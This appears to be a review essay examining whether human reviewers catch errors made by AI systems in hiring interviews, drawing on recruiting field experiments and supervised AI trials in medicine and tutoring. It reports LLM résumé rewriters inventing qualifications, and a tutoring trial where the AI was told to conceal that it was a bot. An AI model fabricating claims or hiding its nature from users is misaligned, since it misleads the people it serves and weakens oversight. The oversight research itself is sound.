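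These explanations arguably contained little new evidence, because participants already had the whole CV and the heatmap only showed which parts had influenced the AI. A recruiter who works from a summary would get new evidence from an explanation that linked an interview score to the audio behind it. Cecil and colleagues' results don't rule out that this would help.

### The accuracy of the AI

Reviewers may also pay less attention when the AI is better. In an earlier study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In his mathematical model, the reviewer gains less from her own effort as the AI improves, so she puts in less. If her effort falls quickly enough, she makes worse decisions with the better AI than she would with a worse one.

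Dell'Acqua tested the idea in a field experiment, hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. The job was in software engineering, according to Harvard's account, and recruiters had to judge each applicant's mathematical ability. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the data came from an international test of adult skills, so the applicants had real maths scores that weren't obvious from their résumés.

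Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. The effect may depend on recruiters' experience. According to the summary of the results in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Ethan Mollick goes further in a popular account that Collins quotes, writing that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

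The finding about automatic selection is weaker than it sounds. A worse AI gives a recruiter more advice that she should reject, so she could follow its advice less often without being any better at spotting its errors.

Buying a less accurate AI is a poor way to keep reviewers alert. Suppose one system makes 60 errors in 1,000 assessments, and its inattentive reviewers change nothing. A cheaper system makes 120 errors, but its reviewers stay alert and wrongly reverse only 2% of its correct assessments. Those reviewers would have to catch about 65% of the errors just to match the first system. That requires a *d′* of about 2.4, whereas the people in Cecil and colleagues' experiments had one of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. An employer could more sensibly keep the accurate system and find another way to hold reviewers' attention.

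### Judging before or after the AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend pre-commitment, where reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Earlier research gives some support for this. *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) compared versions of automated support for choosing applicants. As Kupfer and colleagues summarise the results, people who got a ranking before they could look at the applicants' information were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable than people who looked first. These benefits of looking first are worthwhile, but more satisfied reviewers don't necessarily catch more errors.

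Recruiters who grade before seeing the AI's advice would probably still be influenced by it. Cecil and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted an initial decision towards advice they received afterwards. However, an employer could compare a recruiter's first and final grades to check whether the final ones are usually more accurate.

Kaya and Bogers provide newer evidence about the order of work, from records of real recruiting for 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through this list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

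The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment on this measure. If recruiters had contacted only the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been about 0.70. The actual ratio was 0.81 when they skipped the list and 0.85 when they used it. It was highest, at 0.88, for candidates they found by searching after seeing the list.

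Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first helped recruiters with their later search. That would be evidence against a rule that people should always work before the AI does. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the jobs where they looked at them first may have differed from the others from the start.

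The published figures suggest that the jobs where recruiters used the software's list differed from the jobs where they skipped it. The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the first group of jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the second. This gap of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter made a choice, and the gap among the candidates they finally contacted was only about 0.04. Much of the apparent benefit could therefore come from the kind of job. The study also can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knew which candidates the software should have recommended.

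In a more direct test, researchers would randomly assign recruiters to grade applicants before or after seeing the AI's score, and plant errors in some of the scores. They would also have to record how much time grading takes in each order.

### A human check between two stages

An employer can also place the check earlier, before one program passes a mistake to the next. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, tested this on software that rewrites a résumé to suit a job, then writes interview questions and gives feedback on the answers. If the first step invents a certificate, the second may produce a question about it. The study is a preprint, and its sole author was also the only reviewer in the study. The published results cover only the rewritten résumés.

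Takano used ten fictional résumés with two job descriptions each, and ran every combination three times under each of three conditions, for 60 outputs per condition. In the first condition, the software ran without any safeguard. In the second, it had a *prompt guardrail*, an instruction not to add unsupported facts or exaggerate existing ones. In the third, it had no guardrail, but the process stopped after the rewrite until Takano had checked and corrected the text.

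Takano had unusually good evidence for this check, a sheet listing every true claim in the original résumé and plausible claims that were not in it. The checks followed a fixed order, and sessions lasted at most about two and a half hours. An AI from a different company then counted the unsupported statements.

| | Findings per output | Outputs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.80 | 96.7% |
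| Before the human check | 6.88 | 96.7% |
| After the human check | 2.82 | 75.0% |
| Prompt guardrail | 0.92 | 50.0% |

The human check removed about 59% of the findings, but 45 of the 60 résumés still had at least one. Takano caught all six invented identities, which are easy to recognise when the original has no name on it. Takano often missed subtler errors, correcting only about 55% of new unsupported claims and the same share of dropped qualifiers, such as when "basic" disappears from a description of someone's skills.

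Some of the remaining findings may be debatable. Takano checked 20 outputs by hand and concluded that the AI judge had classified 18 correctly. The disagreements were about borderline embellishments, so a reasonable reviewer might have left some of the flagged phrases alone.

About 99.4% of the true claims were still there after the check, so Takano can have deleted very few by mistake, although the AI judge may have been lenient. The balance between catches and false overrides was much better than in Cecil and colleagues' experiments, plausibly because the sheet let Takano look up which claims were true. But the reviewer also made mistakes. Takano approved one résumé without performing the check, and one of the only two résumés that were clean beforehand had an unsupported claim afterwards.

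A recruiter reviewing an AI interview would have no such sheet and would need to find the evidence in the recording. One reviewer's results can't show how well recruiters in general would do this, but Takano missed errors even with the evidence at hand, which suggests that having it isn't enough to catch them all. Takano proposes software that highlights each difference from the original and flags missing qualifiers. An interview system could similarly show each sentence of a summary beside the part of the transcript it came from.

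The guardrail cost almost nothing and left findings in 50.0% of outputs, compared with 75.0% after the human check. However, this difference could be due to chance, because Takano compared only 20 combinations of résumé and job. The two safeguards also missed different things. Each job description asked for something the candidate lacked, and before the human check, the software falsely claimed the candidate had it in 47% of the measurable cases. This fell to 1.8% after the check, compared with 5.3% under the guardrail. A newer model without a guardrail still produced unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés.

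Takano recommends using both safeguards but did not test them together. Takano suggests that the guardrail would cut the reviewer's burden by 86%, the same proportion by which it reduced the findings. This is probably too optimistic, since the reviewer would have to read the whole résumé whether it contained one error or seven. She would also find nothing wrong in about half of the résumés, and if Dell'Acqua is right about attention, she might start reading them less carefully.

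## Field experiments with AI interviews and human hiring decisions

Unlike the experiments above, three field experiments used spoken interviews with people who had applied for real jobs. Jabarian and Henkel compared AI and human interviewers at PSG. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, 2025) gave only some recruiters an AI-written report on each candidate's interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (*A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026) had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded answers. The recordings were one-way, so no AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

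None of these researchers planted errors in the interviews. They measured how hiring turned out, not what share of the AI's mistakes people caught. The people in each experiment also had different information and different powers:

| Experiment | What people saw | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel, recruiters | Recording, transcript and test results | The interview grade and the job offer |
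| Aka and colleagues, recruiters | CV and an automated match score; some also saw the AI's report, with a link to the video and transcript | Who reached the final interview |
| Aka and colleagues, hiring managers | The candidate, in an interview they held themselves, but not the AI's report | Whether the candidate passed |
| Avery and colleagues, recruiters | The applicant's recorded answers | Their own scores, which they gave independently of the AI |

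### Offers, starts and retention at PSG

PSG received 70,884 applications between 7 March and 7 June 2025 and found 67,056 eligible. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. In the latest version of their paper, from September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel report that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive. The detailed figures below come from the August 2025 version.

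| Share of assigned applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, starts rose by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Zhao and Wei, who reviewed the 2026 version, give 18% for both.

These rates count everyone the computer assigned to the AI, including those who refused to speak to it (5% of AI-led interviews) and those whose interview failed for technical reasons (7%), so the AI group did better despite these losses. In a survey after the experiment, only 15% of PSG's recruiters predicted a higher offer rate for AI-led interviews, and 61% predicted that the interviews would be of lower quality.

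Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. At PSG's walk-in centres, recruiters asked applicants for their choice, so they knew who had picked the AI, and this could have biased how they judged the interview. The comparison between the two assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

A core team of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, or about 1,400 each over three months, although many of those applicants dropped out before anyone had to decide on them. Reviewing AI-led interviews created a backlog. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the average time from first interview contact to offer was 11.5 days with the AI and 6.1 days with a human. These averages include time spent waiting for a recruiter, so they don't measure how long anyone spent listening to interviews.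 They are probably the basis for eWeek's statement that review took about twice as long.

Listening to recordings could also use up the savings from AI interviews. For a low-wage market like the Philippines, Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview at least $1.30. For the AI interview, they count the vendor's price and related expenses but don't mention the recruiter's time for review. If a 15-minute human interview costs $2.48 and listening costs the same per minute, playing all of a typical 9.6-minute AI interview would cost about $1.60, more than the $1.18 saved.

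PSG has an interest in favourable results. Jabarian, one of the researchers, set up the partnership with the firm, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. On 1 August 2025, after the study was complete but before the August version came out, he accepted an unpaid advisory position as PSG's Chief AI Economist. He also renewed a research partnership that gives him access to the firm's data for five more years. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, according to the paper's disclosure.

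Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered the trial reported in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* the day before it began, which gives the main results some protection against selective reporting. Their plan included offers, starts, retention and recruiters' grades, but not the analyses that use applicants' test scores, because they didn't yet know whether PSG would share the scores.

### Higher grades that counted for less

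Recruiters gave AI-led interviews an average grade of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for interviews they had held themselves. These figures are from the August 2025 version of the paper and cover only walk-in applicants, because recruiters didn't have to log grades for remote ones. With AI-led interviews, 15% of applicants got the lowest grade and 68% got the middle one, compared with 28% and 54% with recruiter-led interviews. The share with the top grade was nearly the same.

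Interview grades were also less closely tied to job offers when AI led the interview. A grade one standard deviation higher went with a 9 percentage point higher chance of an offer after recruiter-led interviews, but only about 4 points after AI-led ones. For language test scores, the increase was larger after AI-led interviews, at about 14 points compared with 11. Adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs narrows the gap for interview grades, to about 10 points for recruiter-led interviews and 7 for AI-led ones. The difference for the language test is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when remote applicants are included.

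The AI may have held better interviews. It covered an average of 6.8 topics, versus 5.5 for human recruiters, and had more back-and-forth exchanges with applicants. More of these exchanges were associated with more offers in the human-led interviews. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant. When recruiters each ask questions in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters.

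The topic count makes human recruiters look worse than they were, though. They ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the site, compared with about 7% for the AI. A recruiter who learns early that an applicant can't get to work has no reason to ask about career goals. The number of topics also stopped predicting offers once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores and other differences. Some of the missing low grades may come from applicants whom a human would have turned away early but the AI kept interviewing.

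PSG's recruiters judged the answers, so they did at least part of the work of detecting hiring-relevant signals, which Chicago Booth says AI agents do better than humans.

The higher grades could also reflect leniency. A recruiter who hears an applicant stumble may blame the AI and give a 2 instead of a 1, or may skim the transcript and choose the middle grade because it is safe. Recruiters answered a survey question about whether they applied higher or lower standards to AI-led interviews, but the August paper doesn't report their answers.

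Leniency is unlikely to explain all of the AI group's extra offers. For every 1,000 applications, the AI group had about 10 more offers and 10 more starts than the human group, where about 65% of offers led to a start. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards, they would have made the extra 10 offers to weaker applicants, and we would expect at most six or seven extra starts.

Similarly, 73% of those who accepted an offer after an AI-led interview started work, compared with 69% after a human-led one. But this difference isn't statistically significant in the analysis that adjusts for other factors and allows for similarities among each recruiter's decisions. Starting a job and staying for a month are also limited tests of quality, because a recruiter could overrate someone's problem-solving without it showing in either figure.

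Distrust could explain why recruiters gave less weight to the grades from AI-led interviews. The drop was large among recruiters who said that interviews mattered more to them than tests. Among the others, it was small and could be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel take this as a sign that recruiters treat information from AI-led interviews differently, which is plausible given how many of them expected the interviews to be worse. But grades can also count for less because they are less informative. If recruiters give a 2 to most applicants, good and mediocre alike, they have to rely on something else to choose between them.

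These explanations are compatible. The AI could have held better interviews that recruiters graded a little generously and then partly discounted.

Even if recruiters did discount AI-led interviews, they weren't necessarily good at finding errors, because trusting every such interview slightly less doesn't require knowing which transcripts are garbled. Relying more on the language test is still a sensible precaution, since speech recognition can't distort a written test.

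### The missing comparison

Recruiters graded the interviews they held. When the AI held an interview, the scheduling system assigned a recruiter who had not been in the conversation to grade it. The difference in grades therefore combines the effect of using an AI interviewer with the effect of recruiters grading their own interviews.

Having recruiters grade their own interviews could affect the results in either direction. A recruiter might grade generously because she got on with the applicant, or harshly because she found the conversation tiring. She might also decide during the call whether she wants to hire the applicant, then give a grade to match. That would make her grades look more closely tied to offers even if she had nothing against AI.

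The interviews also differed in format for walk-in applicants, who supplied the main data on grades. Human recruiters interviewed them face to face, while the AI interviewed them by phone at the same centre. A recruiter reviewing an AI-led interview had never met the applicant and had only a recording, so she may have given the interview less weight. She might have done the same with a colleague's phone interview.

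To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group in which recruiters grade interviews conducted by their human colleagues. If recruiters discount those interviews as much as the AI's, it is probably because they weren't present for them. Researchers could also remove the names and the AI's introduction from some transcripts, so that recruiters wouldn't know who asked the questions. Both problems limit only what we can infer about how recruiters reviewed the interviews. They don't undermine the comparison of offers and retention, because the computer assigned applicants at random.

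We can't calculate a catch rate from this experiment, because nobody established which applicants deserved an offer. PSG also gave the researchers transcripts but no audio, so they couldn't check whether the speech recognition software had transcribed the applicants accurately. The August paper doesn't report how often recruiters played a recording. They may have listened carefully and caught most of the misheard answers, or read the transcripts and caught almost none.

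### Interview reports with an unused link

Aka and colleagues worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviewer holds 30- to 40-minute interviews for technical jobs. After each interview, the recruiter gets a report with a rating for each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score from 0 to 100, a proctoring score, and a link to the video and full transcript. Two of the paper's four authors list micro1 as an affiliation.

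For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four jobs, including data engineer, and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They randomly divided the 1,108 who completed it between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw each candidate's CV and an automated score for how well it matched the job, but only one also saw the interview report. Recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed every shortlisted candidate without knowing which group they came from.

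The hiring managers passed 46% of the candidates whose recruiters had seen the report and 29% of the others. The difference could plausibly be anything from 1 to 34 percentage points. Each recruiter stayed in one group throughout, so part of the difference may come from the recruiters themselves. But this comparison has an advantage over PSG's, because the hiring managers had not seen the AI's report and judged the candidates in a new conversation. If the AI overrated a candidate, she could reach the shortlist, but the hiring manager could still find out that she didn't know the subject.

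In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a job as a junior frontend engineer, and a random group of them had to do an AI interview before a recruiter looked at their application. About 75% of those invited didn't complete it. The pass rate in the hiring manager's interview was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from this group than for finalists from the conventional process, but this difference could be due to chance. Recruiters could advance applicants whom the AI had scored below the platform's pass mark. But they had thousands of applications, and any recruiter who saved time by looking only at people who had passed would not have seen those applicants.

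Aka and colleagues report that recruiters typically don't use the link to the video and transcript, though they give no count. This is rare direct evidence of what reviewers do with the material available to them. The better shortlists must therefore have come mainly from the AI's ratings, which gave recruiters information that the CVs didn't, rather than from recruiters checking the AI's work.

About 21% of people who completed the interview in the second experiment listed on their CV at least one required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". To check such ratings, an independent expert watched 60 interviews and judged whether the candidate had shown any proficiency in each skill. The expert and the AI agreed 96.1% of the time.

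That is reassuring overall, but less so for the people who received the worst rating. If 10 of every 100 ratings were "Not Familiar", the four in 100 on which the expert and the AI disagree could all be among those ten. With a separate agreement rate for "Not Familiar", a recruiter could judge the risk of rejecting someone without opening the video.

The reports may be less useful for other jobs. Aka and colleagues used older records from the platform to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often their model ranked a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. Adding the AI's report raised this rate from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, but only from 78% to 86% for others. Junior candidates have short CVs, so an interview adds more information. The researchers therefore treat their results as the upper end of what AI interviews can do. They had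 no data on how well the people hired performed in their jobs.

### Recruiters and an AI scoring the same recordings

Avery and colleagues advertised three technology jobs in the US in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Recorded interviews reduced the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for live interviews. Some of the most qualified applicants were among those who left, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

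Professional recruiters and the AI tool independently scored 1,019 interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, while the recruiters gave higher scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. The share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores.

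The researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job and how senior it was. If the AI's scores are more accurate, a recruiter who replaces them with her own will often make the assessment worse.

But getting a job isn't the same as doing it well. According to Avery and colleagues, most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool, so some of the applicants may have later applied to employers who screened them with the same or similar software. The AI's score would then predict who got hired partly because other employers relied on it. A bias shared by these employers would make the score look more accurate. Performance ratings from people's new jobs would be a better test, though managers can be biased too.

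The recruiters' scores, and how well those scores predicted careers, also changed with the time of day. Recruiters tended to score later answers similarly to the first, and they bunched their scores together more than the AI did. The bunching resembles the middle grades that PSG's recruiters gave to AI-led interviews. The first answer's influence could be a particular problem for someone reviewing an AI interviewer, because if the software garbles an applicant's opening answer, a recruiter who reads the transcript may mark down the rest of the interview too.

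Because recruiters scored these interviews independently, the experiment can't show whether they would have corrected the AI or deferred to it. An earlier paper by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), comes closer to testing this, with two field experiments on recruitment in technology. According to Jabarian and Henkel's summary, giving recruiters access to the AI's scores changed their assessments.

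A recruiter who moves her score toward the AI's could be deferring to it or using good judgment. Suppose she gives an applicant 4 out of 10, then sees that the AI gave 7 and raises her score to 6. She has corrected a mistake if the applicant deserved a 7, but abandoned a correct assessment if the applicant deserved a 4. Researchers could tell these cases apart only with planted errors or another independent measure of what the applicant deserved.

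### Good hires and effective oversight

These results are fairly encouraging for hiring through AI interviews with human review, at least for customer service jobs in the Philippines and junior technical jobs. But better hires don't show that the reviewers catch errors, because an employer can get better hires even if they don't.

Suppose two firms each made 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants with human interviewers, and both switch to AI interviews. At the first firm, recruiters accept all of the AI's output, and 70 decisions are wrong. At the second, the AI's output would lead to 140 wrong decisions, but recruiters catch half of them and reverse no right ones, so 70 remain. Both firms can report 30% fewer mistakes, although the catch rate is zero at the first and 50% at the second.

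The difference matters when the AI starts making more mistakes. If a software update causes another 60 errors at each firm, the first will make 130 wrong decisions, more than it did before it bought the AI, while the second will make 100. The first firm's recruiters were doing nothing that could protect it from the extra errors, and the firm could not have known this from last year's good results.

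Conversely, a firm's hiring might get worse even though reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes, because good applicants refuse to talk to the AI. In that case the firm should reconsider the AI interviewer, but it has no reason to blame the reviewers.

Average outcomes can also hide errors that harm a few people. At PSG, about 36,000 of the 40,103 applications assigned to the AI led to no offer. Many of these applicants never finished the process, and others were unsuitable. If the AI misheard 50 good applicants so badly that recruiters rejected them, the firm's retention rate wouldn't show it. PSG could still make more good hires if the AI's interviews helped 400 other people. Human review is supposed to protect the 50 rejected applicants, though someone who cares mainly about the firm's hiring might accept that trade.

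An employer could find some of these people by using the blind review from Aka and colleagues. It would mix a random sample of applicants rejected after an AI interview with shortlisted candidates and send them all to a hiring manager without saying which were which. If 10 out of 100 rejected applicants passed, the employer could estimate that between about 4% and 16% of all its rejected applicants would have passed. It could then play the recordings of those ten interviews to see whether the AI had misheard the applicants, skipped a question or scored them too low, and whether the recruiter had enough evidence to notice.

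## Trials of supervised AI conversations in medicine, teaching and therapy

Researchers in medicine, teaching and therapy have tested AI systems that talk to patients or students under human supervision. Some supervisors approved the AI's work after the conversation, some approved each message before it was sent, and others watched and stepped in when something went wrong. None of the trials involved job applicants. The AI systems in the main trials communicated in writing, so supervisors did not have to deal with misheard speech.

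### Signing off after the conversation

AMIE is Google's experimental AI for medical consultations. It chats with patients by text and, like an AI interviewer, chooses its next question based on their answers. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called g-AMIE, which takes a medical history but may not give individual medical advice, including a likely diagnosis or a suggested treatment, test or other step. If a patient asks whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE replies that it can't discuss specific possibilities. A second program checks every reply for advice before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times.

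At the end of the chat, g-AMIE summarises what the patient said and asks her to confirm that it is accurate. It then writes a note for a physician, with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message that would tell the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

The physician reviews all this in what the researchers call a "clinician cockpit". The screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician has decided, so the process has an approval point. Ten physicians helped design the screen, and all of them wanted access to the full conversation.

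Actors played patients in 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. For each case, the actor chatted with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians were also barred from giving advice and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who had held the conversation. Another 19 physicians rated the notes and messages before and after the reviewers' edits, so the trial tested the reviewers as well as the AI.

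g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures. For example, it covered 64% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. The comparison favours the AI, because the clinicians had no training in taking histories by text without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google, caution against treating it as a measure of how well clinicians do their normal jobs.

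The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 cases (93.3%). Independent raters judged the physician's decision appropriate in only 30 cases (50%), so they disapproved of the decision on at least 26 of the accepted messages. They thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases and did not have enough information to send it in 6.7%.

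The physicians' edits also rarely improved the diagnoses in g-AMIE's notes. According to the raters, the edits made the diagnoses better in four cases, made them worse in 13 and didn't change their quality in the other 43. Edits improved the diagnoses more often when a human had written the note, in 20% of cases for the early-career physicians and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

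The edits may look worse for g-AMIE partly because its drafts were better. A reviewer whose changes are of mixed quality will tend to improve a poor draft and spoil a very good one. The reviewers and raters may also have had different clinics in mind. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater who wanted those reasons might have given the edited note a lower score. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing, though the recommendations for follow-up care tended to improve.

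The physicians were better at correcting facts. Some notes by both g-AMIE and the clinicians contained details that didn't match the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected such errors, but they base this on a qualitative reading and don't say what share of the errors the physicians caught.

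Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a physician needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different physicians, but it suggests that careful review may take more than half as long as doing the work oneself. At that rate, the employer with 500 fifteen-minute interviews would need about 75 hours to review them, compared with 125 hours to play every recording. The physicians also found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, other clinicians and billing departments at once.

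### Approving each message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) had human tutors check every AI message before students saw it, because a review after the lesson would come too late to stop students from reading bad hints. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi runs an online maths platform. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025.

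Some students got only prewritten hints when they made a mistake. The others chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write the messages herself or supervise LearnLM. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. When supervising, they could approve, edit or rewrite each of LearnLM's drafts, but they had to revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own.

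The tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 74.4%. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove or replace an emoji.

Pacing was the most common reason for a change, accounting for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. One tutor said she overrode drafts because students got frustrated and completely lost interest. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone or persona, and tutors said they liked to add personal touches, such as greeting a student they had helped before. An AI interviewer could also annoy an applicant by repeatedly asking about something she had already explained. A recruiter who reads the transcript the next day can't undo the effect of this repetition on the applicant's later answers.

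Students who chatted with a supervised LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor:

| Students who correctly answered | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on their next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

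The last row is the best test of whether students could apply what they had learned to a new topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

Because these results come from students' answers, tutors couldn't inflate them by approving drafts carelessly. But no students used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' checking added to students' learning. The researchers had good reason not to let an untested system message children unsupervised, but a later trial could compare approval of every message with lighter supervision.

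Tutors may also check each message less carefully as they take on more conversations. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. The tutors switched between supervising and teaching on the same day, which probably helped them stay in practice. An employer who copied only the supervision and gave each reviewer many more chats might get worse results.

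The students couldn't see which kind of chat they were in. The researchers had told them beforehand that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed not to let them know it was a bot. An employer shouldn't copy this part of the design, and doing so in Colorado would probably break the requirement to notify applicants.

In a spoken interview, a person can approve the AI's questions by choosing which ones to ask. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in simulated research interviews, not job interviews, in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026). Each of 17 participants interviewed a researcher who played the interviewee. A second researcher, acting as co-interviewer, entered the interviewee's latest answer into the language model GPT-4o and got up to three suggested follow-up questions. The co-interviewer decided whether and when to ask one, and could edit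 its wording but not add new content.

Participants first commented on the follow-up questions without knowing AI had written them, then again after the researchers told them. Several worried about divided attention, and one said an interviewer who keeps glancing at a screen may seem uninterested in the person speaking. Others feared that the AI might suggest something offensive, such as a remark about an immigrant's accent, though a few thought AI could make fewer mistakes than people if someone was there to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suggest simple controls to approve, hold or skip a question.

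An approval step of this kind could catch a discriminatory question before the applicant hears it, which a review after the call can't do. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the co-interviewer used, edited or skipped a suggestion, and no independent rater judged the co-interviewer's choices. Most participants were also new to this kind of research. The study usefully describes what could go wrong for the interviewee, but it offers no evidence of how often an approver would catch problems.

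### Interpreting an approval rate

LearnLM's 74.4% approval rate could mean that its drafts were good, that the tutors weren't paying much attention, or some of both. If *e* is the share of drafts that are bad, *c* the share of bad drafts that tutors change, and *f* the share of good drafts that they change, then

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many combinations of *e*, *c* and *f* give the same result. Here are two invented ones that both produce LearnLM's approval rate:

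| Per 1,000 drafts | Good drafts, careful tutors | Poor drafts, inattentive tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 20 | 300 |
| Bad drafts that tutors change | 18 | 77 |
| Good drafts that tutors change | 238 | 179 |
| Drafts that tutors approve unchanged | 744 | 744 |
| Bad drafts that students receive | 2 | 223 |

The careful tutors catch 90% of the bad drafts and also reword about a quarter of the good ones to suit the student. The inattentive tutors change about a quarter of all drafts, whether good or bad. Someone who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell the two groups apart.

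The students' results make the second case unlikely for LearnLM, since students would probably have learned less from so many bad messages. But the results don't rule out a smaller number of errors.

After the trial, the supervising tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten. They found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the LearnLM Team reports as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. This count excludes any errors in messages that the tutors approved unchanged. If the tutors had caught half of LearnLM's errors, another five would have reached students, and if they had caught one in ten, 45 would have.

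The tutors were also checking their own and their colleagues' work. An outside maths teacher could have resolved much of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of 300 approved messages, which might take a few hours because the messages are short. If none contained an error, the error rate among all the approved messages would probably be below 1%, or fewer than about 27 messages.

Frequent edits also do not prove that a review was careful. The reviewing physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they read from g-AMIE and the human clinicians needed clinically significant edits, yet the independent raters saw little overall improvement. An employer who sets a target for overrides might get more changes without better decisions. The employer would learn more by having someone else rate a sample of approved and changed assessments without knowing which were which.

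### Monitoring and stepping in

With a human on the loop, success depends on the supervisor noticing the rare message that calls for action.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later used this arrangement to test AMIE with real patients. A hundred people chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a clinic in Boston. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician therefore watched each chat live through a shared screen.

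The physician had to stop the chat if she saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if she thought the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, she spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct any errors.

The supervisors never stopped a chat. They made remarks to three patients, during the chat or just after it. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

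None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 1,200 stops in 40,000 interviews. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and two people left when their chats turned out to involve pregnancy or mental health. Patients knew that someone was watching, so they may have been less likely to test the system's limits.

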